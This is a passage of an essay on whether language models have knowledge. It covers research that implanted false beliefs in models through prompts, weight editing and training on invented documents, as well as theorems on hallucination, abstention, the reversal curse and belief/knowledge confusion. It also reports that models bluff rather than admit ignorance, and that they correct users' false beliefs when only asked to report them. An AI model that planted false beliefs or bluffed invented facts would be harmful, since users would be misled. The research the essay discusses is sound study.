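Researchers can also change a model from outside. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote persuasive instructions into the prompt, edited the weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted. The claims ranged from plausible news to the idea that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

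The researchers tested whether a claim had spread to the model's other reasoning by setting tasks that depended on it indirectly. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write the program for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The researchers then challenged the claim in three ways. They told the model that someone had trained it on a falsehood, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

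| Method | Spread to related tasks | Survived challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Mostly | Often not |
| Direct editing | Poorly | No |
| Training on documents | Mostly | Mostly, except for absurd claims |

Slocum and colleagues found that direct editing often changed one aspect of a claim and left the rest as it was. Meng and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2022 when they changed the city where a network placed the Eiffel Tower, perhaps because the editing method works on single sentences and Slocum and colleagues implanted whole stories. Training on documents implanted claims much more thoroughly. Probes also mostly failed to distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge, although absurd claims left recognisable traces. The model trained on a false law of gravity would use it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise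 a text.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined training with prompting by training models on documents that agreed with whatever facts a special block in the prompt contained. A user could then change the facts by editing the block. This worked better than ordinary instructions, but the models still abandoned the resulting beliefs when users pushed back over several turns.

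When challenged, the models trained on documents often defended their false beliefs with details from the invented stories. These beliefs were stable, consistent with much else that the models believed, and supported by what looked like reasons. So Plato's tether must involve more than resistance to challenge. It has to connect a belief to whatever makes it true, and nothing made the belief about the cake true.

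### Which changes are revisions by reasons

A belief changes for a reason when the change depends on what the evidence supports. Otherwise, one disposition has only replaced another. If the change does depend on the evidence, stronger evidence should move the belief further, opposing evidence should move it back, and other beliefs that depend on it should move too.

A revision based on reading a timetable or a reference note can pass, and the better models come close to passing when the evidence is simple. Sonnet 4.6's corrections also pass. The user gave it no evidence, but the objection prompted it to check, and the calculation gave it a reason to change its answer. Haiku 4.5's reversals without any working mostly fail, because the model was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one.

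Hofweber and colleagues hold that editing a model and training it further are both external modifications, and that from the model's point of view the question of whether they are rational doesn't apply. They add that the model should still be coherent afterwards. In 2024 they also doubted that a language model has evidence, because it doesn't perceive anything. That doubt seems too strong for conversations, since they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and giving a model a document in a prompt is a way of telling it something.

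Directly editing the temperature a model has stored for baking cakes does seem to give it no reason to believe the new one, just as a blow to the head gives a person no reason for a changed belief. Further training is harder to classify, because a model's first beliefs also came from training on documents. If such training can never supply a reason, then the model never had one for believing that Paris is the capital of France. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which training moved models towards claims that were frequent or that came from trustworthy-looking sources. Favoring the better source is a way of responding to evidence, but favoring the more frequent claim may not be, if a hundred documents copied it from one census. Researchers could test whether models respond to evidence or only to frequency by training one model on documents that support a claim well and another on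 the same number of documents that support it badly. If both models came to believe the claim equally strongly, the training would only have replaced one disposition with another.

One reply is that people also revise their beliefs for bad reasons, and nobody concludes from this that people know nothing. He and colleagues compare the drift they found to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who heard a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line went along with it about a third of the time.

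The reply answers the argument that a model which sometimes gives way can't know anything, but it doesn't show that a model knows a particular claim it would drop at the first objection. Some of Asch's participants said afterwards that they had never believed the group and had only gone along with it, so an answer can change while the belief stays the same. A nervous pupil who knows that seven eights are 56 may say 54 when a teacher frowns. We credit the pupil with knowledge partly because the pupil would get back to 56 after working it out again with the teacher out of the room. Researchers could test a model in the same way by having the user withdraw the objection, without saying which answer was right, and then ask the question again.

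## How models trained on finite data differ from people who know in part

One might argue that finite training data rules out knowledge:

1. A language model learns from a finite amount of text.
2. Any finite amount of text fits many different ways the world could be.
3. So a language model can't know which of these is the actual one.

People, like models, learn from finite evidence. A historian may have one damaged archive, and a doctor may have seen a few thousand patients. If finite evidence ruled out knowledge of anything beyond it, the historian would know only what was explicitly recorded in the archive, and the doctor would know nothing about the next patient. Models and people may still differ in what they can know, but the difference must come from something other than having finite evidence, such as how they deal with the gaps in it.

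### What a finite sample supports

A finite sample can support a precise conclusion about things outside it. Suppose researchers pick 1,000 statements independently and at random from everything a model outputs about towns, and find that 900 are true. Let $\hat p$ be the share of true statements in the sample and $p$ the share in the whole source. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two are far apart:

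$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{3.69}{2000}}\approx 0.043.$$

The true rate is therefore within about 4.3 points of 90%. The size of the source doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 statements support the same conclusion whether the source contains a million or a trillion. Halving this margin takes four times as many statements.

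Grote, Genin and Sullivan set out the conditions on such guarantees in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The 95% applies before anyone draws the sample, and an unlucky sample can still mislead. Researchers must also keep the test statements out of training. If they try twenty models on the same 1,000 statements and report the best score, that score will probably be too high. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only statements from the same source as the sample. A test on large cities gives no guarantee about hamlets, and a test from last year gives none if the world has changed since. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of COVID-19 stopped being useful for prediction as the virus mutated. This was a problem for doctors who had learned those symptoms as well as for models.

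Even when all the conditions hold, the result concerns the share of statements that are true and doesn't identify the false ones. Grote and colleagues report Vandenburgh's argument that a guarantee of accuracy is therefore not enough for knowledge. The model must also respond to the right features and still predict correctly in somewhat different circumstances. This is close to the safety condition that the answer from the corrupted population table failed.

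### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a finite training text also forces calibrated models to make some false statements about arbitrary facts. They distinguish these from systematic facts, which follow from a rule. A model can work out from a rule that 572 is less than 120,523, so that fact is systematic. What somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, and so is a birthday. If the training text doesn't give a person's birthday, nothing else in it reveals the date.

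The proof starts by estimating how much the training text has missed, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the text consists of 10,000 birthday notices drawn at random from some source, and that 2,000 of them are the only notice about their person. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next notice will be about someone new is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000}=20\%.$$

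If we remove one notice, the other 9,999 fail to mention the same person only when that notice has no duplicate. This is true of 2,000 of the 10,000 notices, so a notice from this source mentions someone new roughly 20% of the time.

### From missing facts to false statements

The next question is what a base model does with the missing 20%. Kalai and Vempala consider a model that is calibrated in a special sense, where it generates statements roughly as often as its source does. More exactly, if we group statements that the model generates with the same probability, their average probability in the source equals that shared probability. Earlier sections used "calibration" differently, to compare a model's confidence in claims with how often they are true.

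Birthdays the model has seen make up about 80% of what the source produces. If the model repeated only those, they would make up all of its output, and it would be miscalibrated by 20 points. A calibrated model has to give roughly 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. For each new person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and nothing in the training text favours the right one, so about 19.9% of the model's output will be false birthdays.

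The theorem allows for bad luck in the sampling. Let $\widehat{MF}$ be the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, $\text{Mis}$ the miscalibration, $n$ the number of documents, and $r$ the largest possible number of facts per plausible falsehood. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{Mis}-\frac{3r}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

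Suppose there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, as there might be about who ate what, when and where. With 10,000 documents, 20% of facts seen once and perfect calibration, the bound at 99% confidence is $0.2-0.0003-0.062$, so at least 13.8% of the model's statements are false. Birthdays have only 364 falsehoods per fact, so the 0.0003 becomes 0.82 and the bound is negative however long the training text is. The informal argument still makes a rate near 20% likely for birthdays, but this version of the theorem doesn't prove it.

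Kalai and Vempala assume that the source never changes, the documents are independent, each document contains at most one fact and no errors, and the model generates text without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier, and mistakes in the training text would only add to its errors. The most important assumption is regularity, which in its simplest form means that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Regularity fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could predict tomorrow's lunch. It also fails for much of what historians do, so the theorem doesn't cover partial knowledge that grows by inference. For example, if timetables from 1890 and 1910 both list a town's station, a historian can infer that the town had a station in 1900.

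It also relies on a thin notion of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that a "fact" in this framework is any statement the source could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination.

### Generating and judging

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result by comparing two tasks, generating statements and judging them. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The test for the judge is half valid statements and half errors chosen at random. They prove that, for a calibrated base model and a large number of possible errors,

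$$\text{error rate in generating}\;\gtrsim\;2\times\text{error rate in judging}.$$

The factor of two comes from errors that the judge accepts. The model outputs each one with probability above $1/|E|$, but each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in generating as to the judge's error rate on the test.

Anything that makes the judge fail will therefore also produce false output. Causes include missing information and a model badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one.

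The 2025 version also covers prompts and training texts in which some replies are "I don't know". For $N$ training examples about birthdays, of which a share $s$ give a birthday that appears only once, it implies with 99% probability that

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\text{miscalibration}.$$

With 100 million examples and $s=0.2$, a perfectly calibrated base model must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, so the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate of about $s$, so no proof could establish a much higher minimum.

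### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava argue that, under the regularity assumption, a model that gave up calibration to avoid hallucination would also have to stop generating statements absent from its training text. They call the probability of generating such a statement the innovation rate. If the model can't tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, its new statements are no more likely to be true than unseen statements picked at random. With at least a million unseen statements for every fact, at most one new statement in a million would be true on average, and a longer training text wouldn't help a model that kept innovating. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on whether statements are true could break the link between innovation and hallucination.

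In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2026) tested the original theorem on simple models that generated facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then trained small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made some of them miscalibrated. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generated them more often and produced fewer claims that were not in its training data. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. These models are old and small, so the experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than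 for any particular figure for current systems.

### Why abstention escapes the bound

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although many people have concluded from results like these that it is inevitable in general. They describe a system, made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, that never hallucinates because it answers what it can and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The system is badly miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it gives that reply far more often than people do in ordinary text. It can still be calibrated in the usual sense. For example, a credence of 1/365 in each date is right for an unknown birthday, and someone with that credence can decline to name a date.

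A system that answers nothing would also avoid hallucination. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore treats the main issue as coverage, or how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. The simulation by Yona and colleagues in an earlier section showed how many right answers a model may have to withhold if it is poor at telling them from wrong ones.

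People can't guess a stranger's birthday either, so the ignorance the theorem describes isn't unique to models. The birthdays a model has learned are still true, and it may know them. The danger to knowledge is that the model may state learned and invented dates in the same words and with the same assurance. Whether this happens depends on how well the model can detect its own ignorance.

### Noticing that one does not know

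In November 2025, researchers asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for. None admitted ignorance. One answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't even fit. The example comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, who also gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows average scores when a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs one and declining scores zero:

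| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For the consistency check, the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the table is better for comparing conditions than for ranking models.

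All four models did better when they were told the penalty for an error, and they declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, so they must have some information about which answers are doubtful. The improvement from the consistency check suggests that they don't use all of it. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

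People also have an imperfect sense of their own ignorance. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people factual questions and, when they couldn't recall an answer, asked whether they would recognise it. Their predictions were better than chance. But in work published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of eggs produced in the United States, giving ranges they were 98% certain contained the true values. People were severely overconfident, and about 40% of the true values fell outside their ranges, instead of 2%. Feedback reduced the error but didn't remove it. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained, are much better calibrated about rain.

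Kalai and colleagues compare models to students, who guess and bluff in exams because blank answers earn nothing. Outside school, people who make up facts, such as someone's birthday, soon embarrass themselves and learn to stop, but developers mostly judge models by tests that resemble exams. If this explanation is right, models bluff more than people partly because of the feedback they receive, and different training could reduce the difference.

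A model's failure to notice its ignorance can count against its having knowledge, though it doesn't make a true answer false. If a model would have named a town's mayor just as confidently with no information about the town, it is right partly by luck when the name is correct. This applies only to subjects where the model can't tell what it has learned from what it is making up. A model that invents birthdays can still know the capital of France, just as a person who is overconfident about egg production can still know their own address.

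### Remembering the source

Someone who believes that the station has closed can often remember whether the railway company or a neighbour told them. If it was the neighbour, who later turns out to have been joking, the person can drop the belief. Training on a document changes a model's weights but doesn't normally leave a record of which document made the change. If a user asks for a source and the model has no search tool, it has to reconstruct one, and the result may be fictional. Kalai and Vempala mention a court that fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases.

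Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't explain invented references very well. Authors want people to find their work, so a typical article appears on a personal web page, in several indexes and in other articles' references. Few references appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all. This would explain why letting a model consult a database as it answers can help, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

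Human memory for sources is also poor. Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed this in 1989 by having people read a list of names that weren't famous. A day later, the readers were more likely to judge those names famous than other unknown names they hadn't read. The names felt familiar, and the readers had forgotten seeing them on the list.

Forgetting a source does not make a belief false or, as an earlier section argued, stop it from being knowledge, but it does make the belief harder to revise. A historian who discovers that a chronicle is a forgery can use good notes to find which conclusions depend on it. A model trained on the forgery along with millions of other documents has no such notes. Inventing a source is worse than forgetting one, because the reference is false and a reader may take it as evidence.

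Search tools have narrowed this gap more than better memory has. When a model answers from a page it has just retrieved, the page is part of the conversation and the user can open it. Someone still has to check that the page supports the answer and is reliable.

### Carrying a fact across wordings and directions

A person who learns that Jones is the mayor can usually answer both "Who is the mayor?" and "What does Jones do?" Kalai and colleagues list the reversal curse, a model's failure to make this switch, as one cause of hallucination. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described it in 2023, when they found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts stated in one order, and the models did no better than chance when asked in the other order.

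This is less surprising given how models are trained. Training on "The mayor of the town is Jones" raises the probability of "Jones" after "The mayor of the town is", but it doesn't directly raise the probability of "the mayor" after "Jones is". The models could work out the reverse when the sentence was in the prompt instead of the training data, so they understood that the two forms are equivalent but had trouble retrieving the fact from their weights.

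People have milder versions of the same problem. Most of us can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and someone who once read the name of an actor's mother might not recall the actor if they later heard only her name. Human judgements also depend on wording. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people chose the safer of two responses to a disease when the description gave the number of lives saved, but 22% chose it when an equivalent description gave the number of deaths.

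GPT-4 is an old model, and some of the newer results described earlier are better. Smolin and Wilder found that the effects of wording had shrunk considerably in the most capable models, and Slocum and colleagues found that claims learned from documents mostly carried over to related tasks. Testing a new model on the same celebrities would show little, because people have since written about the experiment and may have stated the facts in both directions. Researchers would need new facts that appear in only one order.

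"Jones is the mayor" and "The mayor is Jones" are equally true, so a model's failure to produce one doesn't make the other false. The failure shows that the model's access to the fact is limited, as it is for a person who understands a foreign word when reading it but can't produce it. It doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks the knowledge altogether. But if ordinary rewordings of the same question produced conflicting answers, the model might have no stable belief that could count as knowledge.

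### Telling belief from knowledge

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that the town has no station. Do I believe that the town has no station?" The correct answer is yes, even if the town has a station. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions, including some of this kind. GPT-4o acknowledged the user's belief 98.2% of the time when it was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain these drops, because, according to Science Media Centre Spain, the newest models in the study were more than 90% reliable at judging whether claims were true.

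One explanation is that the models have no concept of false belief. Another is that they have one, but correct false claims whatever the user asked. An earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), gives some support to the second explanation. Models were right 80.7% of the time on tasks about another person's beliefs and only 54.4% of the time on tasks about the user's own. A model with no concept of false belief should have done badly on both. Training models to correct users' mistakes might well produce this pattern.

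The same version also reports that models had a weak grasp of the idea that only truths can be known. That would be a more basic confusion, though Buckwalter and Turri's experiments suggest that people are not perfectly consistent about it either. People also have to learn about false beliefs. If a puppet puts chocolate in a cupboard and someone moves the chocolate while the puppet is away, young children tend to expect the puppet to look in the new place. Older children and adults rarely make this mistake, so they have had a clear advantage over the models in the study on the simplest questions.

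It is uncertain how much of that advantage remains. The test used only the verb "believe". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) used 18 verbs and varied whether the instructions required, allowed or forbade checking the facts. Performance depended on the wording, so it is harder to treat the 2025 figures as a measure of a fixed ability.

A model that fails these questions can still know about towns and stations. Many animals and very young children seem to know where their food is without having a concept of knowledge. The failure matters for knowledge of what other people think. If a doctor asks only what a patient believes, and the model corrects the patient's mistaken belief, the doctor gets a false picture of the patient, even if everything the model states about the disease is true.

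### Going to find out

A historian who doesn't know the mayor's name can look it up at the town hall, but a model with no tools has only its weights and whatever the user supplies. It can reason further, as Sonnet 4.6 did when it redid a sum after an objection, but reasoning won't reveal an arbitrary fact that its training left out.

A search tool removes much of this limitation. The mayor's name may appear nowhere in a model's training text but still be on the town's website. Kalai and colleagues count retrieval and tools among the effective remedies for hallucination, but add that leading models still hallucinate. Some facts also can't be looked up, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public.

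Besides having tools, an inquirer has to know when to use them, which means noticing a gap, choosing a question that would help to fill it and recognising when to stop. In the experiments by Filbry and colleagues, how close models came to an ideal inquirer depended heavily on whether they could reason step by step and run code.

People also often inquire badly. In a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason, participants had to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed by proposing other sets of three. Many proposed only sets that fitted their first guess, and most announced a wrong rule before finding the right one, which was that the numbers increase. The lawyers who submitted invented cases could have looked them up in the legal databases they had access to.

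A person who looks up the mayor's name will often remember it next week. A model's weights stay fixed during use, so it won't have the name in the next conversation unless the system saves it or developers train the model again. A person with severe amnesia who keeps a careful notebook is in a similar position, and it would be harsh to deny that they know what they are reading in it. Having to look things up again makes such a model less like most people, but it doesn't make the answer less true or the model less able to know it during the conversation in which it found it.
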